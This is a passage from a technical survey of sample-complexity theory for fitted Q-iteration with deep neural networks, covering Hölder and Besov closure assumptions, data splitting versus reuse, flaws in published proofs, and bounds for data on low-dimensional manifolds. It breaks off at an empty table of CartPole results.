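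The target functions are Hölder smooth. With smoothness α = 1, a function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. With α = 2, its first derivatives are Lipschitz. In general, if k is the largest integer below α, the derivatives up to order k are bounded, and those of order k change by at most a constant times the distance between inputs raised to the power α − k. The Hölder radius bounds both the derivatives and this constant.

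For functions of d variables with smoothness α, the best possible root-mean-square error from n observations is of order n^(−α/(2α+d)), which shrinks very slowly with n when d is large. With α = 2 and ten variables, a million observations give an error of 0.14 before constants. To get better rates, Fan and colleagues assume that the targets are compositions of simpler functions, f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁, in which each component of gⱼ has smoothness αⱼ and depends on at most tⱼ variables. For example, a patient's prognosis might depend on ten measurements only through a heart score and a kidney score, each computed from three of them. If every function involved has smoothness 2, the rate depends on the largest number of variables any one of them takes, which is three instead of ten, and the error falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

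Rough later stages magnify the errors of earlier ones. A square root, which has smoothness 1/2 near zero, turns an error of 0.01 into 0.1. Stage j therefore has an effective smoothness βⱼ, which is αⱼ multiplied by min(α_ℓ, 1) for every later stage ℓ. The stage with the smallest βⱼ/(2βⱼ+tⱼ) determines the rate. (The printed theorem sets β_q to 1 and the text calls the resulting rate the fastest among the stages, but the proof uses β_q = α_q and the formula picks out the slowest.)

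### Closure, coverage and the main theorem

The closure assumption is that the Bellman operator T⋆ maps every network in the class to a composition of this kind, with the same smoothness, dimensions and radii in every case. Networks can approximate such compositions well, so the assumption is a form of Bellman completeness.

The coverage assumption compares the data distribution μ with the state-action pairs that policies reach from a chosen starting distribution ρ. After m steps under some sequence of policies, a pair has a certain probability, which one divides by its probability in the data. Let κₘ be the largest root-mean-square value of this ratio under μ, over all sequences of m policies. The theorem uses the weighted average

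φ = (1−γ)² Σ over m ≥ 1 of mγᵐ⁻¹κₘ,

whose weights sum to 1. If no single ratio exceeds κ, the mean square of the ratio is at most κ, so φ is at most √κ.

Write β and t for the values at the slowest stage. For rewards of at most 1, the main theorem states that the greedy policy π_K after K iterations satisfies

E_ρ|Q⋆ − Q^{π_K}| ≤ C φγH² |A| (ln n)^c n^(−β/(2β+t)) + 4γᴷ⁺¹H²,

where |A| is the number of actions and c is a constant greater than 3. The network's depth grows like a power of ln n, and s grows like n^(t/(2β+t)), up to logarithms. The first term is what Fan and colleagues call the statistical error, although it also includes the approximation error of the networks. The second is the algorithmic error from stopping after K iterations. Both H² factors come from the error propagation of the previous section.

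The constant C in this formula absorbs a factor of H, which enters the one-step error because the regression targets range up to H. The statistical term is therefore of order H³, as in the bound for finite classes. The printed bound is looser than it needs to be, because the proof gives only the square root of |A| and of the logarithmic factor. The one-step bound is also an average over possible datasets, so the theorem is best read as a bound on the expected loss, although it is stated without that expectation.

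### How the regression rate arises

The one-step bound follows Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, whose argument is now standard for sparse ReLU networks. Write g for the target T⋆Qₖ₋₁, Q̂ for the network that minimises the training loss, and f for any other network in the class. The loss of Q̂ is at most the loss of f. Substituting yᵢ = g + ξᵢ on both sides and cancelling the squared noise gives

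(1/n) Σᵢ (Q̂ − g)² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (f − g)² + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(Q̂ − f),

with all functions evaluated at (sᵢ,aᵢ). If f is the network closest to g, the first term on the right is the squared approximation error. The second term would average zero for a function chosen in advance, but Q̂ depends on the same noise, and a rich class contains functions that match the noise by chance.

The covering number at precision δ, N_δ, limits this effect, because a cover of N_δ functions has a member within δ of Q̂. For N_δ fixed functions, the largest chance correlation with the noise is of order √(ln N_δ/n). The proof replaces Q̂ by its nearest neighbour in the cover, and uses the cover a second time to pass from the average over the sample to the average over μ. The result is

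E‖Q̂ − g‖²_μ ≤ 4 × (approximation error)² + C H² ln N_δ/n + C Hδ,

and the choice δ = 1/n makes the last term negligible.

Rounding the non-zero weights to a grid gives a cover. A small change in a weight can grow through the layers, and *Lipschitz widths* (2021) gives a growth factor of order LWᴸ for a network of depth L and width W with weights of at most 1. The grid must therefore be exponentially fine in the depth, but only the logarithm of its fineness enters the bound. For the sparse class, ln N_δ is at most (s+1) ln(2(L+1)D²/δ), where D is the product of the layer widths, each increased by 1. This bound is about s times a factor that grows slowly with n.

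To bound the approximation error, Schmidt-Hieber divides the input space into small cubes, takes a Taylor polynomial of the target around each grid point, and blends the polynomials. This requires the network to multiply numbers. ReLU units cannot multiply directly, but they can approximate the parabola x(1−x), which is a sum of ever finer triangle waves. Each wave takes one more layer, and m waves approximate the parabola to within 2⁻ᵐ. A product xy is a combination of two such parabolas, so a depth of order ln n is enough. With M cubes, a network with about M ln n non-zero weights approximates an α-smooth function of t variables with an error of order M^(−α/t).

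More cubes reduce the approximation error but raise the covering number. Setting M = n^(t/(2α+t)) makes the squared approximation error M^(−2α/t) and the noise term M/n both equal to n^(−2α/(2α+t)). Taking the square root gives the rate in the theorem.

Fan and colleagues extend the whole argument to two-player zero-sum games. The maximum in the target becomes the value of a matrix game, and |A| becomes the product of the two players' action counts.

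### A million transitions per iteration

Suppose the target has smoothness 2 and effective dimension 4, and each iteration receives a million new transitions. The best number of cubes is then M = 1,000, which makes the squared approximation error and the noise term both 0.001. The one-step error is about 0.03, ignoring constants, logarithms and horizon factors. Halving this error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a linear class.

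The omitted factors are large. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and its cube is over 2,600. The proof gives only the square root of this factor, but that is still 51, enough to raise 0.03 above 1. Schmidt-Hieber's explicit formula allows about three trillion non-zero weights for this example, though he did not try to keep the constants small. At γ = 0.99, H³ is another factor of a million. So the theorem describes how the error scales with n, but it gives no guarantee about the policy at this sample size.

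The number of iterations, K, multiplies the data requirement. At γ = 0.99 the algorithmic error is 40,000 × 0.99ᴷ⁺¹, and reducing it to 1, which is 1% of the maximum value, takes about 1,054 iterations. At a million new transitions per iteration, this requires more than a billion transitions. If the whole dataset has a million transitions, each iteration gets about 950, and the figure of 0.03 rises to 0.18. Reusing the same data at every iteration avoids splitting the dataset. In general, K must grow like H ln n to keep the algorithmic error below the statistical error.

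Fan and colleagues write that the rate cannot be improved for Hölder-smooth targets. This is true of a single regression, where Schmidt-Hieber proves a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for a broad range of compositions. That result does not imply that every method for learning a policy has the same limit. For instance, Duan and Wang's bound for linear policy evaluation is better than the worst-case sum of the regression errors.

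### Does the closure assumption hold?

Smooth random transitions are the favourable case because they produce the smoothing effect that Munos and Szepesvári relied on. If the reward and the next-state density are both smooth in s with radius R, the image of every network has radius at most R(1+H), however steep the network is. The radius can still be very large when the system is nearly deterministic. If the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation w, second derivatives of the image can be of order H/w², which is 10,000H for w = 0.01.

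Fan and colleagues argue that closure can hold even for deterministic dynamics, s′ = h(s,a), where

(T⋆f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ f(h(s,a),a′).

Every ReLU network is Lipschitz, and so is the maximum of several. Therefore, T⋆f is a composition of Hölder functions whenever r and h are.

This argument works for each network separately, but the theorem uses one radius for the whole class and treats it as constant while the class grows with n. No constant bounds the Lipschitz constants of all the sparse ReLU networks as the class grows. In Schmidt-Hieber's construction, a network multiplies a number by w without using a weight above 1 by copying the number to w units and adding up the copies. This gives a slope of w with about 2w non-zero weights. The cap on the output does not prevent this, because a network can first cut off its input at H/w and then multiply the result by w. With 1,000 non-zero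 weights, one such step gives a slope of nearly 500, and splitting the weights between two successive steps gives about 60,000.

With deterministic dynamics, there is no averaging over next states to remove these slopes. If an action leaves the state unchanged, T⋆f contains γ times the maximum of f, with nearly the same slope. The approximation error for a function with Lipschitz constant B is of order B·M^(−1/t). Since B can grow at least as fast as M, this bound does not shrink as the class grows. The example therefore does not establish the closure assumption with fixed constants.

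One could repair it by limiting the slopes directly. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of the norm limits on its layers, which stays fixed if the depth and the limits do. But a sparse class with this limit would need a new approximation proof, since the existing one uses steep networks. One could instead try to show that the functions LSVI produces never become steep, which Fan and colleagues do not attempt. Either way, the rate would be slower, because networks and maxima have kinks, so in general the outer stage has smoothness 1 even if r and h are much smoother. With four state variables the rate would be n^(−1/6), or 0.1 for a million transitions.

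Later work often assumes closure outright. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), which estimates the whole distribution of returns, assumes that the Bellman operator maps functions in the network class into a Hölder class.

### The global minimiser and Appendix B

The first inequality in the regression argument holds only if Q̂ has the lowest training loss in the class. Fan and colleagues say that they focus solely on statistics and assume "that the global optima of (3.4) can be reached", where (3.4) is the least-squares regression in each iteration. If training stops at a loss η above the minimum, the right-hand side of the inequality increases by η.

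Schmidt-Hieber keeps this term, the average gap between the fitted network's training loss and the minimum. His theorem shows that the gap does not worsen the regression rate if it is below the squared rate, up to logarithms. For larger gaps, he proves upper and lower bounds showing that the network's squared error is of the same order as the gap. In the example with a million transitions, the squared rate is 0.001 before constants and logarithms, so the training loss has to be within roughly 0.001 of the unknown minimum.

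In Appendix B, Fan and colleagues make what they call "an initial attempt" to analyse training as well. They use a network with one hidden layer of 2m units, fix its output weights at random signs, and train only the input weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one new transition, then moves the weights back into a ball of radius B around their starting values if they have left it. Every LSVI iteration starts from the same initial weights and returns the weights averaged over its gradient steps. When m is large, the network is almost linear in its weights inside this ball, which makes the regression nearly convex.

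They also assume that the Bellman operator maps every such network to a function that random features of this kind approximate well. With a number of gradient steps proportional to m, the expected loss is then of order

φγH²(B^(3/2)m^(−1/4) + B^(5/4)m^(−1/8)) + γᴷ⁺¹H².

This result does not assume an attainable minimiser, but its rate is much slower. With B held constant, the term m^(−1/8) is still 0.18 for a million units, and halving it takes 256 times as many units and transitions.

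The appendix does not justify the assumption in the main theorem, because the two results concern different networks. The main theorem requires deep networks with far fewer non-zero weights than data points. In the example, the number of non-zero weights is about √n, up to constants and logarithms. The appendix requires a shallow network whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. The work on global convergence that Fan and colleagues cite is also about overparametrised networks. They give no training algorithm that reaches the minimum for the sparse class.

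## Deep networks fitted repeatedly to one dataset

Data splitting makes every iteration an ordinary regression, but it leaves each of the K iterations with only 1/K of the transitions. Most implementations instead fit every network to the whole dataset. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues analyse this version of LSVI for sparse ReLU networks, for both policy evaluation and policy learning. Their data requirement no longer has a factor of K, but it grows faster as the target error ε shrinks. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how smooth the regression targets are.

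### How reuse biases the targets

Reusing the dataset breaks the regression identity E[yᵢ | sᵢ,aᵢ] = (T⋆Qₖ₋₁)(sᵢ,aᵢ), which holds for fresh data. In the two-state example, the effect appears in the third round. Suppose "go" leads from A to B with probability 1/2, everything else is deterministic, and the dataset contains two attempts to go from A. After the second round, staying in A has value 0.36, and going has value 0.16, 0.48 or 0.80, depending on whether none, one or both attempts reached B. The best value in A is therefore 0.36, 0.48 or 0.80.

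An attempt that reached B now gets the target 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, and an attempt that ended in A gets 0.8 times the best value in A. But if an attempt ended in A, at most one attempt reached B, so the best value in A can be 0.36 or 0.48 but not 0.80. Averaged over all possible datasets, the target is 0.89. With fresh transitions it would be 0.93, the same as the average of the exact Bellman image. Reusing the data lowers the average target because a failed attempt has already lowered the value of A, which is then used to compute that attempt's next target.

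With a hundred attempts the bias would be tiny, since one outcome hardly changes the mean. A single transition can change the fit of a network with many weights much more, so a proof has to bound this effect.

### The missing step in Le, Voloshin and Yue

Le and colleagues introduced the FQE algorithm, which reuses the same data at every iteration, and they state a guarantee for general non-linear function classes. They measure the size of a class by its pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions. For a ReLU network with W weights and L layers, the pseudo-dimension is of order WL ln W. According to their theorem, reaching a one-step error of ε requires a number of transitions proportional to H⁴ times the pseudo-dimension, divided by ε². They present this as an improvement on earlier analyses, in which the number of transitions scaled as ε⁻⁴.

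After the step "Consider Q_{k-1} fixed", the proof applies a deviation inequality for independent samples. This inequality requires the n training targets to be independent draws with mean (T^πQₖ₋₁)(s,a). The target for a new transition has that mean, but the training targets are not independent draws with that mean, because the previous round fitted Qₖ₋₁ to the same transitions. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues point out this mistake and enter "N/A" for the paper's sample complexity in their comparison.

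The mistake invalidates the proof, but the rate may still be correct. For a finite class, one can require the inequality to hold for every pair of a fitted function f and a previous function Q. There are |F|² such pairs, so ln|F| becomes 2 ln|F| in the bound. Chen and Jiang used this idea in 2019.

Le and colleagues' guarantee for learning under constraints, such as a limit on how often a car brakes, needs a similar correction. Their algorithm learns a policy with FQI and then evaluates it with FQE on the same dataset. The FQE theorem assumes the policy was chosen in advance, but this one depends on the data.

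### Spikes and Besov spaces

Analysing networks also requires an assumption about the regression targets. Fan and colleagues used Hölder smoothness, which depends on a function's roughest point. For example, a function on [0, 1] might be zero except for a smooth spike of height 1 and width w = 0.01. It changes by about 1 over a distance of w, so its Hölder constant is roughly 1/w^α, or 1,000 for α = 1.5, however flat the function is elsewhere. A clinical reward that dips sharply around one dangerous dose has this shape.

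A Besov norm can average the changes over all inputs instead of taking the largest. The spike occupies 1% of the interval, so the average change over a distance of w is about 0.01, and dividing by w^1.5 gives 10 instead of 1,000.

The exact definition uses repeated differences. Let Δₕf(x) = f(x+h) − f(x), and let Δₕʳ be the result of taking this difference r times, which gives zero for any polynomial of degree below r. The modulus of smoothness is

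ω(t) = sup over ‖h‖ ≤ t of ‖Δₕʳf‖ₚ, with r = ⌊α⌋ + 1.

The exponent p determines how the norm averages the change, from the mean absolute change at p = 1 to the largest absolute change at p = ∞. The Besov seminorm has a second exponent, q. For q = ∞, it is the supremum of ω(t)/t^α over t > 0, and for finite q, it is the q-th root of the integral of (ω(t)/t^α)^q dt/t over t > 0. Adding ‖f‖ₚ gives the Besov norm. When p = q = ∞ and α is not an integer, the functions with a finite Besov norm are the Hölder functions.

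Nguyen-Tang and colleagues choose these spaces partly because Suzuki showed that deep ReLU networks can adapt to functions that are rough in some places and smooth in others. For such functions, these networks outperform estimators that are linear in the observed targets, such as kernel regression.

### Besov dynamic closure

Besov dynamic closure is the assumption that the Bellman operator maps every network in the sparse class to a function whose Besov norm and largest absolute value are both at most 1. Like Fan and colleagues' closure assumption, it is a form of Bellman completeness.

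Some condition of this kind is hard to avoid. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) proves that for any algorithm using n transitions, there is an MDP with S states and one action, and a class of two functions, on which the algorithm's expected mean-squared Bellman error exceeds the smallest in the class by at least order min{1, √S/n}. With 10¹² states, choosing well between two functions can therefore take about a million transitions. Ordinary logs contain only one next state for each state-action pair. A second, independent next state for every pair would remove the difficulty, because it would make it possible to estimate the noise in the targets.

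Besov closure holds if the expected reward r(s,a) and, for each next state s′, the transition density P(s′|s,a) are Besov functions of s and a. Their norms bound the norm of the network's Bellman image, however steep the network is, just as smooth random transitions do for Hölder targets. This condition does not cover deterministic dynamics, which have no transition density.

The assumption has a restrictive side condition, α > d/min(p,2), where d counts the state and action variables together. With ten variables, the smoothness α must exceed 5 when p ≥ 2 and 10 when p = 1. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues write in the workshop paper that the targets may be discontinuous, such as when α ≤ 1/2 and p = 2. The side condition excludes this case, because p = 2 requires α > d/2, and d/2 is at least 1/2. In general, any Besov function with α > d/p is continuous.

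For the same reason, Besov closure does not cover all of the earlier theory, although the paper presents it as a generalisation. Fan and colleagues' theorem allows targets with ten variables and a smoothness of 2, as well as compositions whose convergence rate depends on fewer variables.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof takes all values to be at most 1, which amounts to multiplying the rewards by 1−γ. Errors are therefore fractions of the largest possible value. Let ε₁ be the desired root-mean-square error of each regression. The theorem requires

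n ≳ ε₁^(−2−2d/α) ln⁶n + ε₁⁻² (ln(1/δ) + ln ln n),

where ≳ hides a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors after K iterations satisfy

|V̂ − V^π| ≤ √κ H ε₁ + √H γ^(K/2) for evaluation,

V⋆ − V^{π_K} ≤ 2γ√κ H² ε₁ + 2H^(3/2) γ^(1+K/2) for learning, averaged over starting states.

The workshop version and the lemma behind the second bound have 4 in place of each 2. The horizon factors in front of ε₁ come from the general error propagation. The exponent K/2 instead of K comes from bounding a root-mean-square distance.

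To get a final error of ε, one sets ε₁ to about ε/(√κ H) for evaluation and ε/(√κ H²) for learning, and takes K to be of order H ln(1/ε). Up to logarithms, the sample complexities are then

κ^(1+d/α) H^(2+2d/α) ε^(−2−2d/α) for evaluation,

κ^(1+d/α) H^(4+4d/α) ε^(−2−2d/α) for learning.

With d = 4, H = 10, κ = 4, ε = 0.1 and a smoothness of 8, evaluation takes about 8 million transitions and learning about 8 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a smoothness of 4, they take 1.6 billion and 16 trillion. These are not practical estimates, because the omitted factor ln⁶n alone is about 140 million at n = 8 × 10⁹.

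The side condition forces d/α below 2, so the exponent of 1/ε is always below 6. The exponent stays bounded as the dimension d increases only because the condition requires the smoothness α to grow with d, so the result does not escape the curse of dimensionality.

The network that achieves the bound has about N non-zero weights, a depth of order ln N and a width of order N ln N. N grows as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on d/α. The exponent is 0.19 for d/α = 1/2 and 0.3 for d/α = 1, and it approaches 2/5 as d/α approaches 2. In the example with a smoothness of 4, this gives roughly 9,000 non-zero weights for 1.6 × 10¹³ transitions, ignoring constants. A network this wide has room for far more than N weights, so almost all of its weights are zero.

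The printed algorithm has an error in its evaluation output. It returns the root-mean-square of Q_K over starting states and the policy's actions, √E[Q_K²], whereas the value of a policy is the mean, E[Q^π]. The two can differ even when Q_K is exact, so more data would not remove the error. In the two-state example, the policy that picks each action half the time has Q^π = 2.2 for staying in B and 0.8 for going. Its value from B is 1.5, but the root-mean-square is 1.66. The proof uses the mean, so the theorem holds for the corrected output.

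### A bound for every possible target

To deal with the dependence between Qₖ₋₁ and the data, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all possible previous networks at once. For any network Q in the class, let f̂_Q be the network that LSVI would fit if it built the targets from Q. For a Q chosen before seeing the data, the regression identity holds. The actual Qₖ₋₁ depends on the data, but it is still a member of the class, so

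maxₖ ‖Qₖ − T⋆Qₖ₋₁‖²_μ ≤ sup over Q in F of ‖f̂_Q − T⋆Q‖²_μ.

They call this double uniform convergence. An ordinary regression proof already needs a bound that is uniform over the fitted functions, and here it must also be uniform over the targets.

For a fixed Q, let f̃ be the network closest to T⋆Q. Write ℓ(f) for the squared difference between f and a target built from Q, E for the expectation over new data, and Eₙ for the average over the dataset. Then

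‖f̂_Q − T⋆Q‖²_μ = E[ℓ(f̂_Q) − ℓ(T⋆Q)] ≤ (E − Eₙ)[ℓ(f̂_Q) − ℓ(T⋆Q)] + Eₙ[ℓ(f̃) − ℓ(T⋆Q)].

As with fresh data, the inequality relies on the attainable-minimiser assumption, and an optimisation gap of η would add η to the right-hand side. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues cite methods for training sparse networks, but the proof does not use them.

The term with E − Eₙ measures how much better the fitted network looks on the training data than on new data. To bound it, the proof uses Rademacher complexity. Draw a random sign σᵢ = ±1 for each data point xᵢ = (sᵢ,aᵢ), and find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs. The average of the best correlation,

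Rₙ(F) = E[sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)],

indicates how well the class can fit pure noise.

This quantity gives a loose bound for least squares because it includes functions too far from the target to be good fits. Local Rademacher complexity includes only functions whose mean-squared distance from the target is at most r. For a linear class with p features, it is of order √(rp/n), so it shrinks with r. If the squared error is known to be at most r, the local bound gives a new limit of order √(rp/n), and the step can be repeated with that limit as r. The limits stop shrinking near r = p/n, the solution of r = √(rp/n). Without localisation, the bound on the squared error would be √(p/n).

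Duan and colleagues use the same tool for FQI with finite, linear, kernel and sparse linear classes. For linear functions with ten features and a million transitions, their complexity terms are 0.0045 without localisation and 0.00002 with it, ignoring horizon factors. They consider episodes of fixed length and assume a separate, independent dataset for each time step. Each regression therefore uses different transitions from the one that supplied its targets, which avoids the dependence caused by reusing data. They give no explicit bound for deep networks.

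For networks, the relevant class consists of all differences between a network and a possible target. Its complexity depends on the covering numbers of the networks and of the targets. A sparse class with N non-zero weights has a log covering number of about N(ln²N + ln(1/ρ)) at precision ρ. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use the closure assumption, so all targets lie in the unit ball of the Besov space, whose log covering number is of order ρ^(−d/α). The localisation argument starts from the trivial bound of 1 on the squared error and halves it repeatedly until it reaches the smallest radius that these covering numbers allow.

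The other term, Eₙ[ℓ(f̃) − ℓ(T⋆Q)], reflects approximation error. Its expectation is the squared distance from T⋆Q to the nearest network, which is of order N^(−2α/d). But the term itself is an average over the dataset and has to be small for every Q at once, so the proof needs another inequality that is uniform over the targets. Choosing N to balance the approximation error against the complexity then gives the theorem.

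### Reuse compared with splitting

The comparison table in the journal version by Nguyen-Tang and colleagues lists Fan and colleagues' bound for data splitting as

κ^(2+d/α) H^(5+2d/α) ε^(−2−d/α) ln(H²/ε).

With u = H²/ε, and apart from κ, the bound is u^(2+d/α) × H ln u for splitting and u^(2+2d/α) for reuse. Splitting multiplies u^(2+d/α) by the number of iterations, H ln u, while reuse multiplies it by u^(d/α).

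In the example, u is 1,000 and H ln u is 69. With a smoothness of 8, u^(d/α) is 32, so reuse has the better bound. With a smoothness of 4, u^(d/α) is 1,000, so splitting has the better bound.

| Bound on the number of transitions (d = 4, H = 10, κ = 4, ε = 0.1) | Smoothness 8 | Smoothness 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data reuse | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Data splitting, as listed | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Data splitting, with the same κ as for reuse | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ |

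The last row corrects for Fan and colleagues' different coverage measure, φ, which is at most √κ. The paper's table uses one symbol for both measures, with a note that definitions vary. After the conversion, the factor κ^(2+d/α) becomes κ^(1+d/(2α)), and the advantage of reuse at smoothness 8 shrinks from a factor of nearly 9 to 1.5.

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues recommend reuse for long horizons and splitting for short ones. They give H > d/(α−2d) × ln(1/ε) as the condition for a strong advantage, and say it often holds in practice. However, the ratio of the listed bounds is κH^(1−2d/α)ε^(d/α) ln(H²/ε). Ignoring κ and the logarithm, this exceeds 1 when ln H, rather than H, is greater than d/(α−2d) × ln(1/ε). For d = 4, α = 12 and ε = 0.001, H must therefore exceed 1,000, while the printed condition gives a threshold of only about 7. The condition also assumes α > 2d. If the smoothness α is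 below 2d, a longer horizon favours splitting, ignoring the logarithm.

### Is the extra data necessary?

A single regression with α-smooth targets needs about ε^(−2−d/α) observations, while the bound for reusing one dataset across iterations is about ε^(−2−2d/α). In the workshop paper, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues call this gap "expected" because the targets depend on the data. They do not prove that reuse needs the extra data, and in the journal version they leave a lower bound to future work.

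The extra factor arises in the approximation term. To make the squared error smaller than ε², the proof covers the set of targets at a precision of order ε². The log covering number of the Besov ball at that precision is ε^(−2d/α), which the inequality multiplies by ε⁻². For α = d, the approximation term therefore needs ε⁻⁴ samples, while the localisation step would need only about ε^(−3.3). A single regression needs ε⁻³.

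A much smaller cover suffices because each target is the Bellman image of a network, not an arbitrary Besov function. If two networks differ by at most ρ everywhere, their images differ by at most γρ, so the images of a ρ-cover of the network class cover all the targets to within γρ. The log of the number of these images is about N(ln²N + ln(1/ρ)), which grows only logarithmically in 1/ρ.

The ordinary regression bound then applies to each target in this finite cover. Requiring the bound to hold for all targets at once adds the log of their number to the noise term, roughly doubling it. Replacing Qₖ₋₁ by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the squared error by order ρ, and ρ can be as small as 1/n. The squared one-step error is then of order N^(−2α/d) + N/n, up to logarithms, as with fresh data. Taking N = n^(d/(2α+d)) gives the ordinary regression rate while using the whole dataset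 in every iteration.

With this rate, the example would need (√κH²/ε)^(2+d/α) = 2,000^(2+d/α) transitions, which is 1.8 × 10⁸ for a smoothness of 8 and 8 × 10⁹ for a smoothness of 4. Both are 69 times fewer than splitting needs with the same κ. So the reversal between the two smoothness levels comes from how the proof covers the targets and is not a reason to split a dataset in practice. For Hölder targets, the smaller cover also removes the need for α > d/2, because that condition controls the complexity of the Besov ball.

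### When are the targets smooth?

All of these rates depend on α, which a practitioner cannot read off a dataset. For one family of systems, Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, derives the smoothness of the targets from the physics of the problem. The state follows a controlled diffusion,

dX = b(X,a) dt + σ(X,a) dW,

where b is the drift, W is Brownian motion, and b and σ may also depend on time. The noise must have at least some minimum strength in every direction of the state space. A vehicle whose random disturbances act on its velocity, but not directly on its position, does not satisfy this.

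One Bellman update holds the action fixed for a time step τ and then takes the best action. The maximum over actions introduces kinks wherever the best action changes, but averaging over the random motion during the time step smooths them out. Qi proves that the updated function has second derivatives in the state that are Hölder continuous with some exponent h between 0 and 1, so its smoothness in the state, in the terms used here, is 2 + h. It is only Lipschitz in the action, because the drift, noise and reward are assumed only to be Lipschitz in the action and the update does not average over the action that the agent has just chosen.

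This level of smoothness is too low in many problems for the theorem on data reuse, which requires a smoothness greater than d/2. With continuous actions, the targets have a smoothness of only 1 in some directions, and d is at least 2 (one state variable and one action variable), so the condition fails. With finitely many actions and a separate network for each, a smoothness of 2 + h is enough for up to four state variables, or five if h exceeds 1/2. Smoother drift, noise and reward functions would generally give smoother targets.

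Qi exploits the difference between states and actions by processing them in separate parts of a network. For a fixed time step, the network's width grows like ε^(−d/(2+h)) + ε^(−m), where d now counts only the state variables and m counts the action variables. With four state variables, one action variable and h = 1/2, the exponents of 1/ε are 1.6 and 1, compared with 5 in a general approximation bound for Lipschitz functions of all five variables. Qi's bounds apply to approximation when the drift and noise are known, and the paper does not analyse learning from a finite dataset.

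The smoothing weakens as the time step gets shorter, because the noise has less time to act. If the function before the update is Lipschitz in the state, the bound on the norm of its image grows like τ^(−(1+h)/2). With h = 1/2, reducing τ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by about 32. If the function is only known to be bounded, the bound on the norm grows like τ^(−(2+h)/2), a factor of about 316 for the same reduction, but it holds however steep the network is. In a discounted problem, a shorter time step also means more decisions per unit of time, so H rises in proportion to 1/τ. Recording and acting a hundred times as often therefore makes the targets harder to approximate and increases the number of steps over which errors accumulate.

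## Low-dimensional data and coverage measured by the function class

The rates for deep networks depend on the number of input variables, D, unless the regression targets are compositions of simpler functions. This makes the rates useless for pictures. A colour picture of 40 by 150 pixels has D = 18,000. At the ordinary regression rate n^(−α/(2α+D)), halving the error takes 2^(2+D/α) times as much data. With a smoothness α of 2, that factor is 2⁹⁰⁰², a number with 2,710 digits. For a hundred sensor readings, it is still about 4.5 quadrillion. The theorem on data reuse does not apply to pictures of this size unless α exceeds 9,000.

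A better proof cannot remove this problem in general. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a lower bound by Gao and Han for estimating treatment effects, which shows that the amount of data needed grows at least exponentially with D even though the rewards are smooth.

But most combinations of 18,000 numbers never occur as pictures of a given system. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart balances a pole, four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the rate depended on this intrinsic dimension, d = 4, halving the error would take only 16 times as much data.

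### Convolutional networks on a manifold

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of this kind for policy evaluation. It assumes that all state-action pairs lie on a compact d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, meaning a surface that looks like d-dimensional space near every point. The surface must also have positive reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, while a surface that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach.

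Episodes have H steps, and rewards are not discounted. The dataset contains n independent transitions for each step, Hn in total. LSVI works backwards from the last step. The regression for step h uses only the data for that step and the function already fitted for step h+1, so no two regressions share transitions.

The function class consists of convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. As in Besov dynamic closure, the Bellman operator must map every network in the class to a Besov function with a bounded norm. The smoothness condition is now α ≥ d/p + 1, with the intrinsic dimension d in place of D.

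To show that such networks can approximate the targets, Ji and colleagues cover the manifold with small balls. Within each ball, a linear map projects the manifold onto its tangent space, which gives every point d coordinates. Piecewise polynomials in these coordinates approximate the target. The network identifies the balls that contain the input by computing its squared distance to each centre, then adds up the corresponding local approximations. With N pieces per ball, the error is of order N^(−α/d).

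The resulting bound is

E|V̂ − V^π| ≤ C c H² n^(−α/(2α+d)) (ln n)^(5/2),

where c measures coverage. The exponent no longer contains D, but the constant C includes the factor D^(3α/(2α+d)). Combining it with the rate gives (D³/n)^(α/(2α+d)), so the bound says nothing until n exceeds D³, which is about 6 trillion for the pictures above. The factor comes from the size of the networks, whose blocks have a number of layers of order D and about D² weights per layer. A version for ordinary feed-forward networks is much better in this respect. It replaces the factor by a separate term √(D/n), which falls to 0.1 at 1.8 million transitions per step, and the remaining constant depends only on ln D.

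The theorem also requires the data to lie exactly on the manifold, not just near it. Independent noise in every pixel or sensor would violate this assumption by pushing the data off the manifold in all D directions. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) makes the same assumption for evaluation from preference data and cites evidence that pre-trained language models can have a low intrinsic dimension.

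Ji and colleagues define each fitted function as the exact minimiser of the training loss over the convolutional class. This class has no cap on the number of non-zero weights, so the minimisation doesn't require a search over sparsity patterns, but it is still non-convex. For a million transitions per step, with α = 2 and d = 4, the theorem requires about 1,000 blocks, ignoring constants. It also allows output weights as large as n raised to a power of order D.

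### The CartPole experiment

Ji and colleagues estimated the value of a CartPole policy over 100 steps from pictures, each represented by either 18,000 or 4,500 numbers. The policy's true value was about 65.2. Their networks had three convolutional layers and a linear output layer. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the experiments do not use the exact minimisers that the theorem assumes. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

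| Transitions per step | Target policy's data, 18,000 inputs | Target policy's data, 4,500 inputs | Mixed data, 18,000 inputs | Mixed data, 4,500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
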